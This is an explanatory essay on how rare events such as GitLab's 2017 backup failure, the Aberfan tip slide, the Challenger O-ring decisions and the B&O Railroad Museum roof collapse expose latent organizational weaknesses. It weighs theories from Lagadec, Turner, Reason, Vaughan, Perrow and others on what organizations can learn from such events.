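# Rare events as audits of organizational weakness

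## Rare events, latent weaknesses and the idea of an audit

Organizations sometimes face events for which almost nothing in their own history has prepared them, such as a fire, a sudden split in the leadership, or the failure of trusted equipment. Researchers have long asked what people can learn from such events, and some compare a crisis to an unplanned audit. On this view, a crisis strains parts of the organization that ordinary work does not, and whatever fails was already weak. Managers often reorganize based on one such episode, so it matters how far the comparison holds.

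On January 31, 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects online, was trying to repair a lagging copy of the main database and deleted the data on the wrong server. The engineer stopped the command within a second or two, but about 300 gigabytes were already gone. GitLab's review of the incident, *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), reports that when staff looked for the daily backups, the storage folder was empty. The backup program was an older version than the database and had been stopping with an error. It sent an email about each failure, but the receiving mail server rejected the emails because they lacked the right signature. Nobody had switched on disk snapshots for the database servers because staff assumed the other backups were enough. They rebuilt the site in about 18 hours from a copy that an engineer had made by hand six hours before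 the deletion, for a different purpose.

The company's ordinary reporting had given no sign of any of this. An inbox with no failure notices could mean either that the backups were working or that the notices weren't arriving. Nobody had tested the backups, because nobody was responsible for doing so. GitLab's handbook now describes daily automated tests that restore the company's databases from backup.

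### Four terms

A *rare event* is an event of a kind with which an organization has little or no earlier experience, even if it is common elsewhere. Engineers somewhere delete the wrong database fairly often, but such a loss is still rare for a company that has never had to rebuild its main database from nothing. Some researchers use the term more narrowly. Plutarco and colleagues (2020), in *Organizational Rare Events*, start from a literature in which such an event has a historical character, spreads through the media and mobilizes people, and they add the feelings of those who live through it. That definition suits famous events but would leave out a failure that no outsider noticed, however much the staff learned from it.

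A *latent weakness* is a flaw in routines, coordination, structure or equipment that does no visible harm until an event puts stress on it. For example, GitLab's database ran for almost a year with a connection limit of 8,000, which was far too high. The setting caused no trouble until the night of the outage, when engineers had to restart the database and it would not start.

A *routine* is a repeated pattern of action that several people use to get a piece of work done. At GitLab, making backups, checking them and practicing recovery could have formed a routine, but the company had automated the first step and left out the other two.

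*Organizational learning* is a change in what an organization knows or does that results from experience and can outlast the people who had that experience. An engineer who resolves never to type that command again has learned something, but the organization has learned when even a new engineer who has never heard of the outage works with backups that somebody tests.

### Learning when there is little to repeat

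Much of the research on organizational learning concerns repeated work. *Why (we think) facilitation works*, an article on improving health care, cites many studies, across many industries, in which performance rises as workers gain experience with the same routines. Hospitals adopting minimally invasive heart surgery are one example. The process resembles natural selection in that people try variations in how they work, pick the ones that give better results and keep them.

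The organizational theorists Barbara Levitt and James March described organizational learning as a cycle in which people interpret an experience, build that interpretation into a routine, and evaluate how the routine turns out. *How can health systems sustain lessons drawn from emergency contexts?* (2025) applies these steps to hospitals and health agencies after the pandemic. Frequent work keeps the cycle going, but after a rare event it can stall at evaluation because years may pass before anything tests the new routine.

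Suppose a company has one serious data loss in ten years, and each year carries the same independent chance of a loss. The estimated rate is 10 percent a year, but the 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of rates consistent with the record, runs from about a quarter of one percent to about 45 percent. For a task that people have done a thousand times with a hundred failures, the estimate is also 10 percent, but the interval is only about 8 to 12 percent. Now suppose the company rewrites its backup procedure. Even if the new procedure changes nothing and the true rate is still 10 percent, the company has about a 35 percent chance of no loss in the next ten years. If there is no loss, the managers will probably credit the new procedure.

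The best-known statement of this problem is "Learning from samples of one or fewer," a 1991 article by March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz. They had in mind organizations such as an army that has seldom fought or an airline that has had hardly any fatal accidents. Each has strong reasons to learn from its history, but that history contains too few such events to learn from in the usual way. Waiting for a larger sample is not a solution, because every further observation would be a lost battle or a crashed plane. The words "or fewer" refer to events that almost happened and events that people only imagine, which the three researchers also counted as possible material for learning.

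March, Sproull and Tamuz proposed learning more from each event. Mahfouz, Labib and colleagues (2019), in *Operationalizing Learning from Rare Events*, list similar methods for humanitarian relief work: recording more aspects of a disaster while it is still going on, comparing different interpretations of it, and judging the outcome by more than one set of preferences. These methods give a fuller account of the one case, but they also turn up more possible causes while the number of cases stays at one. March, Sproull and Tamuz saw a further difficulty, which is that an organization needs interpretations its members can agree on as well as correct ones.

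People's reactions to rare events also make learning harder. In *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* (2009), a review of the research, William Starbuck observes that people see many oddities and much outside interference in a rare event. This discourages the organization as a whole from learning, presumably because a freak accident seems to call for no change. Uncertainty also leads to wishful thinking, reliance on prior beliefs, and playing to an audience. According to Starbuck, the content and strength of prior beliefs have the most influence on how people react, which is a problem if the event was studied to correct those beliefs.

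### Where the audit image comes from

Writers on crises usually credit the phrase "brutal audit" to the French researcher Patrick Lagadec. Lagadec (1993) was slightly more guarded in *Preventing Chaos in a Crisis*, writing that a crisis "can in some ways be considered as an abrupt and brutal audit." Lagadec added that anything people had failed to prepare becomes a difficulty at once, and all the weak points show up together.

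The sentence belongs to a discussion of preparation, and most of Lagadec's examples are of preparation that existed only on paper. In one, a fire barrier meant to hold for thirty minutes burns down in less than five, because the builders did not follow the blueprints and nobody ran the checks. Lagadec also quotes the memoirs of Maurice Grimaud, who headed the Paris police during the unrest and strikes of May 1968. French civil servants and military officers had worked out detailed plans to keep trains, aircraft, fuel deliveries and broadcasting going through a general strike. All the plans assumed that the power stations and the grid would keep running. None of the plans worked, and Grimaud's main explanation was that nobody had tested them.

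In *Managing the Unexpected*, a book for managers, the American organizational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe (2007) quote Lagadec's passage accurately and extend the idea in two ways. First, they count small surprises as mild audits, and warn that mild audits which nobody recognizes often turn brutal. Second, they widen the range of weaknesses an event can expose. Crises seldom resemble the ones people plan for, so an event can reveal failures that no plan covered. It can also reveal a weak capacity to recover. Recovery depends on broad experience and on people's ability to improvise and keep their tempers.

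Their main example is the Cerro Grande fire of May 2000. Crews at Bandelier National Monument in New Mexico set out to burn 300 acres to clear fuel that might feed a larger fire. The "burn boss," the person in charge on the ground, had rated the job as low to moderate in complexity, using a rating scale from the internet. The scale posted there was the wrong one, and nobody at the five federal agencies concerned had noticed. The right one would have rated the burn moderate to high and called for more people, both on the slope and on standby. At three in the morning, with six people left to hold a surprisingly active fire, the burn boss asked for a fresh crew of twenty. The dispatcher had no authority to approve the request and had to wait for a supervisor who came in at seven. The crew arrived at eleven. A helicopter had come half an hour earlier, without a bucket for water. Early that afternoon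 the fire escaped, and two days later winds of up to 50 miles an hour drove it toward Los Alamos, where it destroyed 235 homes and 39 laboratory buildings.

The wrong scale and the dispatcher's lack of authority were both in place before the wind rose, so the case shows latent weaknesses coming to light. It is much weaker evidence of how unusual those weaknesses were. Investigators went through the paperwork for this burn because the fire had escaped, and other burns with equally poor paperwork may have ended as planned without anyone checking. Weick and Sutcliffe also chose the fire to illustrate principles they already held. Lagadec warned that critical investigators who dig into the past almost always find something, since no system works perfectly.

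A planned audit guards against some of this. The auditors and their client agree in advance on when the work will happen, which units and records it will cover, and what standard those must meet. In a crisis nobody chooses any of these. The timing at GitLab was lucky, because without the copy made by hand that afternoon the company would have lost almost 24 hours of data instead of about six. The scope was also accidental. So many people came to watch the recovery that the company's public monitoring site could not handle the traffic, a flaw unrelated to backups. The customers' code repositories were undamaged, so the outage did not show whether staff could have restored them. Nobody had set a standard in advance for how long an outage GitLab could have and still pass, so readers of the postmortem may disagree about whether 18 hours was a disgrace or a decent recovery by people whose tools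 had all failed at once.

An unplanned audit has a large advantage over a planned one because nobody can tidy up beforehand. The French strike plans had satisfied the officials who wrote them, and might well have satisfied an auditor who read them.

Lagadec has also argued for planned audits. The working paper *Audit des capacités de gestion des crises* (2009) calls for an urgent audit of the capacity to manage crises, and the article *New audits for new challenges* calls for one at every level, from international bodies to the companies that run critical infrastructure. Perhaps for that reason, readers sometimes confuse the two senses of "audit". A fire-science library's summary of the 1993 book presents the "brutal audit" as something an organization can hold before a real accident to anticipate errors, whereas in the book the accident itself is the audit.

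### Two views of a rare event

*Experiencing the Improbable* (2009), by Joseph Lampel, Jamal Shamsie and Zur Shapira, offers a framework for comparing how rare events affect learning. It starts from two views of what a rare event is.

On one view it is a probability estimate, usually calculated from how often the event has occurred. Someone who thinks this way about the GitLab outage wants to know how often companies lose a main database and what the loss costs, and is willing to pool GitLab's record with those of other companies. The arithmetic about one loss in ten years, and the pessimism that follows from it, belong to this view.

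The other view treats a rare event as an occasion for sensemaking, which means working out what is going on and what to do about it. On this view, an event is rare because particular features of it stand out to the people involved, partly because of what those people do and pay attention to. The audit image fits this view much better than the first. So does the argument in *Learning Through Rare Events* (Christianson et al., 2009), a study of a railroad museum, that rare events set off learning because they expose weaknesses. A single outage is enough to establish that the backup folder was empty, but the investigator has to go back to counting to find out how often such folders are empty and whether a given repair will prevent the next loss.

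Lampel, Shamsie and Shapira also sort events into four classes, according to whether their potential *impact* and potential *relevance* are high or low. In the summary by Mahfouz and colleagues, an event has potential impact when it triggers learning, and potential relevance when it affects how much the organization will be able to learn in future.

The GitLab outage would be high on both. It led to an inquiry that listed fifteen repairs, and daily restoration tests now let staff discover a broken backup within about a day. A hailstorm that shuts an office for an afternoon would be low on both. If a light aircraft crashed into a company's warehouse, the impact would be high because managers would investigate for months, but they might find little that helped them learn from anything else.

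The remaining class, low impact with high relevance, is the most troubling, and one of Lagadec's cases fits it. In June 1972 a DC-10 airliner had a close call over Detroit involving its cargo door. Afterward an engineering director at Convair, the company working on the door's design, wrote in a memo that cargo doors would come open again within the aircraft's next twenty years of use. The director recommended pressing the manufacturer, at the highest level of management, to fix the cabin floor, which could fail catastrophically when that happened. Nobody acted on the memo. In 1974 another DC-10 crashed at Ermenonville, in France, killing 346 people.

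## How weaknesses build up unseen in routine work

DC-10s flew for almost two years between the Convair memo and the crash at Ermenonville, and nearly all of those flights landed safely. Those landings showed that the aircraft could fly with its cargo door shut, but not how the cabin floor would respond if the door came open, because an ordinary flight never puts that load on the floor. Many organizational weaknesses stay hidden in the same way, because routine work tests only the parts of an organization that it uses.

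### Turner's six stages

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, studied what happens in organizations during these quiet stretches. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) compared the official inquiries into a slide of coal waste in the South Wales mining village of Aberfan, a train crash at Hixon and a fire at the Summerland leisure center. His book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) extended the comparison to eleven years of British inquiries. The retrospective *Barry Turner* sets out the six stages he found, which the Aberfan disaster can illustrate.

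At first, conditions are "notionally normal," meaning that people share beliefs about what is dangerous and take precautions that fit them. In the coal industry, the familiar dangers were underground, and people saw waste heaps, known as tips, only as somewhere to put the rubble.

During the *incubation period* that follows, events that contradict the shared beliefs pile up while people overlook or misread them. This can last decades. According to a University of Oxford article on the work of the political scientist Iain McLean, the mine's waste had been building up on the ridge above Aberfan for fifty years, over sandstone with springs beneath it. Other waste tips had already slid, including a large one that came down after heavy rain in December 1939 at Cilfynydd, about five miles away. The Tribunal that later investigated Aberfan devoted almost 100 pages to earlier slides, according to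 the American Geophysical Union's blog site (AGU, 2016). The National Coal Board, which ran the mines, had still not recognized sliding tips as a serious threat.

The third stage is a *precipitating event*, which brings the accumulated problems together and reveals them, and the *onset* of the disaster follows at once. At 9:15 a.m. on October 21, 1966, Tip no. 7 began to slide from 500 feet above Aberfan. McLean (2009) writes in *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath* that nobody saw it coming because the valley was in low cloud. By AGU's figures, about 105,000 cubic meters of waste traveled some 500 meters, engulfed sixteen houses and a junior school, and killed 144 people, most of them children.

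During the fifth stage, rescue and salvage, people drop enough of their old beliefs to cope with what is in front of them. In the last stage, which Turner called cultural readjustment, an inquiry works out what happened, and people revise their beliefs and rules. In 1969 Parliament brought tips under safety law. Before the slide, the signs of danger had been a loose collection of complaints, old reports and springs marked on a map. The inquiry defined the danger clearly or, in Turner's terms, turned an ill-structured problem into a well-structured one.

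Turner warned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight, but that doesn't excuse everyone. The Coal Board maintained for weeks that nobody could reasonably have expected the geology under the tip. AGU quotes the Tribunal's finding that this "explained nothing."

### What keeps the signs apart

One recurring feature of the incubation periods Turner studied was the *decoy*, a visible problem that draws attention away from a larger one. In 1963 the local council wrote to the Coal Board about the danger from coal slurry behind the village schools in Aberfan. Slurry and flooding were visible nuisances, and the two bodies could write to each other about them for months without anyone asking what lay under the tip.

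Organizations also dismissed complaints from outsiders. Turner linked this to power. A strong organization can define which hazards count, and people who see the situation differently have to argue against the official definition. Other features were safety rules that were outdated or that staff ignored, visitors or trespassers nobody had planned for, and a reluctance to fear the worst even when things had begun to go wrong.

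The most general feature was scattered information. Tombs (1990) quotes a passage in which Turner says that disasters arise when people with the power to act lack the relevant information at the right time and in a form they can use. In *Disaster Incubation*, Chris Ansell relays the sociologist Andrew Hopkins's list of ways this can happen. Nobody may have the information at all. Someone may have it without seeing why it matters, or several people may each hold a piece. The information may fit none of the categories the organization uses to sort its problems. Or staff may not pass bad news up to senior managers, which is the only one of these failures that has to involve someone keeping quiet.

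Turner explained that weaknesses often build up unseen because organizations achieve some coordination by persuading their decision-makers to "neglect the same kinds of consideration." If every engineer reopened every assumption each morning, nothing would get done. But colleagues who have learned to ignore the same things are less able to catch one another's omissions.

One person can choose a bad site, but only an organization can supply the machinery, wages and decades of orderly work needed to pile a huge amount of waste on it. Turner thought the last error before the disaster was relatively unimportant because so many causes were already in place.

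### Why several things must fail at once

In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) named the two kinds of cause involved. *Active failures* are slips, mistakes and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually immediate and brief. *Latent conditions* come from decisions, not necessarily bad ones, by designers, managers and writers of procedures, and can lie dormant for years. At GitLab, the deletion on the wrong server was an active failure, while the outdated backup program and the rejected emails were latent conditions. "Latent condition" is a slightly broader term than "latent weakness", since Reason includes circumstances such as fatigue and understaffing, which make errors more likely.

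Reason pictures how the two combine as a stack of slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a layer of defense, such as an alarm, a trained operator or a procedure, and each has holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens only when holes in many slices line up at the same moment.

Multiple safeguards can hide decay. Suppose a plant faces a hazard every day and has four independent safeguards, each out of order one day in ten. All four fail together about one day in 10,000, or once in 27 years. Then one safeguard stops working for good and nobody notices. The plant is now ten times as dangerous, with an accident expected about every three years. Even so, it has a 69 percent chance of getting through the next year without one, compared with 96 percent before. A manager who judges safety by counting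 accidents would probably see no change.

Real safeguards are often less independent than this. At GitLab, for example, staff did without disk snapshots because they trusted another safeguard, which was broken.

Reason concluded, hopefully, that people can find and repair latent conditions before an accident, whereas the exact form of an active failure is hard to foresee. Sidney Dekker, a later safety researcher, thought Turner and Reason too mechanical. In Ansell's summary, Dekker objects that they focus too much on finding the broken component, when organizations may drift away from safe practice as they adapt to competing demands. This objection is strongest when the standard for judging a component changes along with the component, as happened at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

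### How O-ring damage became normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch these rings.

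In a 1977 pressure test, before the shuttle had ever flown, the joint opened when it should have closed. An engineer at NASA's Marshall center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable." On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. The shuttle returned safely, and nobody raised the damage at the top-level review before the next launch.

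After a flight in February 1984 damaged rings in both boosters, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing, which left a margin of about 5 percent. On that basis, Marshall recorded that the damage was no reason to delay future launches. It now accepted a limited amount of erosion, although the rings were not supposed to erode at all.

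In January 1985, during the coldest shuttle launch so far, at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, hot gas passed a primary O-ring and heated the backup behind it. Thiokol's verdict was "not desirable but is acceptable." Three months later, a primary O-ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum. The backup eroded somewhat but held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, then imposed a formal launch constraint, but he waived it for six flights in a row.

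The waivers had some engineering basis. Before each launch, technicians pumped air into the joints to check for leaks. Engineers concluded that at 100 pounds per square inch, putty in the joint could hide a ring that wasn't sealing, so they raised the pressure to 200. But the air also blew holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the rings. As the pressure on the nozzle joints went from 50 to 100 to 200 pounds, the share of flights with ring trouble there rose from 12 to 56 to 88 percent. The check that reassured people about the rings was contributing to the damage, and witnesses from both NASA and Thiokol told the commission they had known of the connection.

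In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the *normalization of deviance*. When a sign of danger appeared, engineers acknowledged and reviewed it, managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When the next sign appeared, they compared it with what they had accepted last time, so the limit could move a long way without anyone deciding that it should. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that they "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk."

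In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the signs seemed less alarming at the time. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, and engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. For example, Thiokol attributed the January 1985 damage partly to the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Eventually the signs became routine, and repeated damage seemed to show that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. NASA's funding depended partly on keeping to the schedule, and that pressure made it harder to stop for a problem the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

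The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, called the decisions "a kind of Russian roulette," in which people lowered their standards because they had got away with it last time. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's reply that nobody was playing roulette, since engineering analysis and the success of later missions had convinced people that flying was safe. Vaughan's account of what most of them believed fits the record better, because they calculated erosion to a thousandth of an inch, which people who think they are gambling don't usually do. But Feynman was right that past success was weak evidence of safety. Challenger's last launch followed 24 shuttle flights without a loss. Even if every launch had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would have been a 38 percent chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

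Not everyone was convinced. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, wrote to the company's vice president of engineering that the company had been wrong to accept that the shuttle could fly without fear of failure, and that a similar leak in one of the joints between booster segments could kill people. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling wrote a report on the team working on the problem and began it with the word "HELP!"

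### What each level knew

These warnings mostly stayed at the lower levels of the organization. After the cold launch of January 1985, Thiokol prepared an 18-page analysis that listed low temperature as a factor. For the top-level review, the analysis was cut to a single chart that listed the risk as acceptable and omitted temperature. Senior shuttle managers apparently never learned of Mulloy's launch constraint. In December 1985 Thiokol asked to have the whole O-ring problem marked closed, though nobody had solved it. The engineer who drafted the request told the commission that he had done so because he was asked to.

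The evidence about cold was also scattered. Thiokol's bench tests in 1985 showed that a squeezed ring at 100 degrees kept contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 degrees it had not regained contact after ten minutes. Damage in flight was also more common in the cold. All four launches at 63 degrees or below had heat damage in the joints between booster segments, compared with three of twenty at 66 or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance of damage on all four cold launches would be well under 1 percent. But on the eve of Challenger's launch, with the joint expected to be at 31 degrees, the managers compared only the flights with damage. Those flights were spread across the temperature range, so the comparison did not show the link with cold.

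The Presidential Commission concluded that the people who made the final decision did not know the recent history of the joint or the engineers' continuing opposition, and would very probably have stopped the launch if they had. Vaughan puts less weight on missing facts. People throughout NASA knew that the rings were eroding, but those responsible for oversight depended on the project's own engineers to tell them how much it mattered. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*, in which the division of work obscures how serious a problem is even if nobody hides anything. The same arrangement preceded the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Both accounts can be true, because reviewers were mainly told that the risk was acceptable, and a reviewer who was told only that had little reason to ask for the tests behind it.

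### Accidents that nobody could have foreseen

Turner, Reason and Vaughan all describe warnings that somebody could, in principle, have acted on. The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents come without such warnings. They happen in systems that are both *complex* and *tightly coupled*. Parts of a complex system can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily follow, and tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in.

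Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) describes how moisture from a blocked filter tripped the valves that supplied cold water to the cooling system. The backup valves were shut, and a tag hanging from a switch covered the light that would have alerted the operators. Then a relief valve failed, but its indicator showed that it had worked. Each of these faults could happen in any large plant. A system with a thousand parts has about half a million possible pairs of faults and 166 million sets of three, so no one can test them all, and nothing distinguishes the dangerous combination before the accident.

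If Perrow is right, an accident of this kind is a poor audit. Downer points out that the same combination of failures is unlikely to recur and that engineers learn little from it. They can move the tag and fix the valve, but the next accident will probably involve other parts.

*Barry Turner* quotes the reply to Perrow that Turner and a colleague, Nick Pidgeon, made in the 1997 edition of *Man-Made Disasters*. They argued that complexity and coupling had proved hard to use in analysis and were probably not independent of each other, and that Perrow's account was too deterministic. Perrow's claim was also narrower than its reputation suggests. In a later passage quoted in the same article, he wrote that only a few disasters were system accidents and that the "vast majority" had organizational and social causes. On that estimate, organizations can still learn something from most disasters.

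Another reply came from researchers, mainly at Berkeley and the University of Michigan, who studied organizations that do dangerous work with few accidents. These *high-reliability organizations*, as the researchers called them, included American nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control centers and nuclear power plants. Reason summarizes their findings. The organizations run by rank in ordinary conditions, but in an emergency control passes to the experts on the spot. Staff expect to make errors, rehearse the failures they know about and try to imagine new ones. When something small goes wrong, they look for a wider fault it might be part of, whereas NASA had raised the pressure of a leak check.

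This is good evidence that some organizations manage complex and tightly coupled work better than others. It is weaker evidence against Perrow, who wrote about accidents so rare that a good organization might go decades without one. The researchers chose their cases partly because they had almost no catastrophes "over several years," and by that measure the shuttle program would have looked reliable in 1985. They also watched people at work, which is better evidence than a clean record. But to show that rehearsal and wariness prevent disasters, they would need to compare these organizations with others that had the same habits and failed anyway.

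Routine work also conceals weaknesses because people keep a system safe by constantly making small adjustments, and when the adjustments work, nothing happens that anyone would record. James Reason repeats Karl Weick's description of reliability as "a dynamic non-event." If a deck crew on an aircraft carrier prevents a collision by quickly changing its plan, the accident statistics look the same as if there had been no danger, and a manager who wants to cut the crew will find no evidence in them against doing so.

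## How an interruption exposes weaknesses and unused abilities

A routine's dependencies are often easiest to see when it stops. An *interruption* is a break in routine activity that forces people to ask what is happening and what to do. Most interruptions are small, such as a late delivery or a colleague's sick day. In *Learning Through Rare Events*, the organizational researchers Marlys Christianson, Maria Farkas, Kathleen Sutcliffe and Karl Weick treat a rare event as a much larger interruption of the same kind. They studied the Baltimore & Ohio (B&O) Railroad Museum, where half the lower roof of the main building collapsed during a snowstorm.

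*After the Storm Has Passed* (Lee, Lampel and Shapira, 2020) describes a rare event as an audit of an organization's *response repertoire*. This repertoire includes the routines, habits and roles that people have experience with, and their ability to combine these in new ways. On this view, a crisis can reveal unused abilities as well as faults.

### The storm and the roof

The railroad company CSX had turned the museum into an independent nonprofit in 1990. By 2003 it was short of money and visitors and had shelved a plan to redevelop its 40-acre site, as Gunts (2004) reported in the Baltimore Sun. Its director, Courtney Wilson, was organizing a festival for the coming summer, the Fair of the Iron Horse, to mark the 175th anniversary of American railroading. He expected it to attract close to a million people. Augustine (2009), in *The B&O Railroad Museum*, a teaching case for business students,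 calls the fair a planned "turning point." It was also a rare event for the staff, because the original fair was held in 1927.

In mid-February 2003 a snowstorm left 28 inches of snow on Baltimore, and the wind piled much of the snow on a railroad museum's roundhouse onto one side of the roof. The roundhouse, a circular repair shop from 1884, held the museum's most valuable locomotives. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *After a Calamity, a Railroad Museum Is Back on Track* (2005) reports that at 11:15 p.m. on February 16, two sections of the roof gave way and broke a sprinkler main. Steven Johnson, the facilities director, found four inches of water on the floor. The deputy director told him by phone to get out, but Johnson shut off the utilities first. By ten the next morning, 11 of the 22 lower roof sections were down. The wreckage had cut a three-inch gas line, which could have caused an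 explosion if Johnson had left the gas on.

Engineers soon found that the snow was only part of the explanation. Their internal report, which Reginald Fields described in the Baltimore Sun that September, found that in some places the strongest points of the 80-foot trusses were not under the posts that carried the weight of the roof. The trusses also lacked proper bracing, so they twisted as the snow built up. Because there was no ceiling, a trained observer could have seen these problems from the floor. But William Rockey, the engineer who wrote the report, said that an odd-looking design can still be sound if the materials are strong enough. Tests showed that the iron and wood were well below modern standards, but those tests were done only after the collapse.

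There had been earlier chances to find the problems with the roof. Workers restored the building, including its roof, in the mid-1970s, according to a news report reposted by the rail union BLET. About eight years before the collapse, engineers inspected the roof of another building at the museum and found fractured trusses and rotting timber. They did not inspect the roundhouse roof because the roundhouse was not part of that project. A weakness of planned audits is that inspectors can find serious trouble in one building without having instructions to check the next.

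After the collapse, the engineers examined the roundhouse's smaller upper roof, which had come through the storm undamaged, and found the same problems. Replacing it cost about $2 million, which the insurance did not cover.

The insurance had other gaps. It paid about two-thirds of the estimated $30 million cost of recovery, but only $5 million for damage to the locomotives and other exhibits, far less than experts thought the repairs would cost. It covered salaries and running costs for only a year, but the museum stayed closed for 22 months. The policies had these limits before the roof collapsed, but the limits had done no harm until then.

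### What the staff found they could do

On the morning after the first sections fell, Stefanie Fay, who ran the museum's fundraising, changed the main phone number on its website to her home number. She took calls from television stations, arranged interviews, and opened a restoration fund at a bank. Then, as Augustine recounts, she asked Wilson to let her handle the insurance claim. Policyholders with a claim that large usually hired a public adjuster, a firm that deals with the insurer for them, but Wilson gave the job to Fay. It is impossible to know whether a professional would have got more money, but before the collapse nobody had any reason to ask whether Fay could do this work.

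Wilson told the rest of the staff to "tear up your job descriptions" and put them into teams for the most urgent work. The housekeepers joined the collections team and helped sift the wreckage so that nothing valuable was thrown away. They saved a rare tea bag from an exhibit about dining-car waiters, among other things. In the third edition of *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe use the museum to illustrate "deference to expertise," which means letting whoever knows most about a problem make the decisions, whatever their rank.

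An auditor who visited in January 2003 would probably have checked each employee's work against their job description. The housekeepers would have passed, but the auditor would not have learned that they were good at spotting small artifacts in a heap of slate.

### Interpreting, relating and re-structuring

Farkas and Christianson interviewed the museum's staff in October 2006, more than three years after the collapse. The research team combined these interviews with documents, including annual reports, the announcement canceling the fair, and a talk by Wilson. They followed a series of interruptions over about three years, including the collapse, and concluded that three "organizing routines" became stronger and broader during that time. The museum's actions can illustrate each routine, though this classification is not the researchers' own.

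*Interpreting* means working out what has happened and what it implies. The record snowfall was at first the obvious explanation for the collapse, and it would have called for little more than repairs. Once the engineers traced the failure to the design of the trusses, the museum had to ask whether the undamaged upper roof was safe too.

*Relating* means making and using connections between people. Fay's rerouted phone line is a small example. While the staff were working out of their cars, it let reporters, donors and insurance firms reach one person who could act on what they told her.

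*Re-structuring* means changing who does what and with which resources. Wilson did this when he replaced job descriptions with teams.

These routines were useful because the interruptions kept coming. In February 2004, nine months before the museum could reopen, the coverage for salaries ran out. Fay had to raise nearly $1 million to keep it going, but by then she had a working fund and had been in contact with donors for a year.

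The article's main distinction is between learning "from" a rare event and learning "through" one. People learn from an event when they draw lessons for similar events in the future. At the museum, this meant stronger trusses with better-placed load points. People learn through an event when dealing with it changes what they know and can do, as happened with Fay and the insurance claim. The researchers think the second kind matters more.

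Learning through an event partly avoids the problem of small samples. Better trusses help only in another great snowfall, which may not come for decades, while a staff that has learned to work in teams can use the skill the following week. But this kind of learning is harder to check. Almost anything people do in an emergency will teach them something, so a claim that the museum learned through the event needs evidence that the new ability was real and that the museum lacked it, or did not know of it, beforehand.

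The researchers' boldest claim is that the collapse gave the organization an opportunity to change its identity from a museum to an "attraction." Wilson told Gunts that a catastrophe "forces you to examine your core values." By the time the museum reopened in November 2004, the staff had rewritten the exhibit labels for a wider audience than railroad enthusiasts and given more space to the people who built and ran the railroad. The museum later added wooden trains for children to climb on and a wheelchair-accessible platform for train rides.

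### Nineteen hospitals and a doctors' strike

"Adapting to environmental jolts," a 1982 article by the organizational researcher Alan Meyer, allows comparisons that a single museum cannot, because the same interruption hit nineteen hospitals at once. In May 1975, anesthesiologists in the San Francisco area stopped all but emergency work to protest the rising cost of malpractice insurance. Surgeons could not operate without them, so the hospitals lost patients and income for several weeks. Meyer called the strike a *jolt*, meaning a temporary disturbance that is hard to foresee and potentially harmful. He compared jolts to earth tremors, which can expose weaknesses in a building.

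The strike was a natural experiment. Every hospital faced the same strike, so differences in how they responded probably came from the hospitals themselves, though a hospital that did a lot of surgery had more to lose.

The hospitals' responses to the strike varied widely, and some looked odd until Meyer considered what the hospitals had been like before. Some absorbed the shock and then returned to their old ways of working, which Meyer called *resiliency*. Others kept new practices from the strike, which he called *retention*. Executives also used the strike to display leadership and make unrelated changes.

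Meyer compared four features that the hospitals had before the strike:

- *strategy*, or which services and patients a hospital pursued;
- *structure*, meaning its formal rules and divisions;
- *ideology*, its members' shared beliefs about what the hospital was for;
- *slack*, or spare resources such as cash reserves.

Ideology and strategy predicted how hospitals responded to the strike better than structure or slack resources did. Strategy and slack mainly affected whether a hospital could withstand the strike. Ideology had more influence on whether it learned anything lasting from it, while formal structure tended to hinder that learning.

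Structure and reserves are the easiest features for a planned audit to examine, because they appear on an organization chart and a balance sheet. Shared beliefs are much harder to document. Meyer (1982), in *How Ideologies Supplant Formal Structures And Shape Responses To Environments*, looked for them in the stories, language and ceremonies of nineteen hospitals. He found that hospitals with harmonious beliefs had simple structures, while those with conflicting beliefs had elaborate ones. That may be one reason the museum, with 49 full- and part-time staff, could abandon its job descriptions so easily. A large company with several layers of management might find it much harder.

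Nineteen hospitals is a small sample for ranking four predictors. If one predictor had a correlation of 0.6 with how well the hospitals adapted, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.83. The interval for a predictor with a correlation of 0.4 would overlap most of that range. The finding that beliefs and strategy mattered is therefore more secure than the exact order of the predictors.

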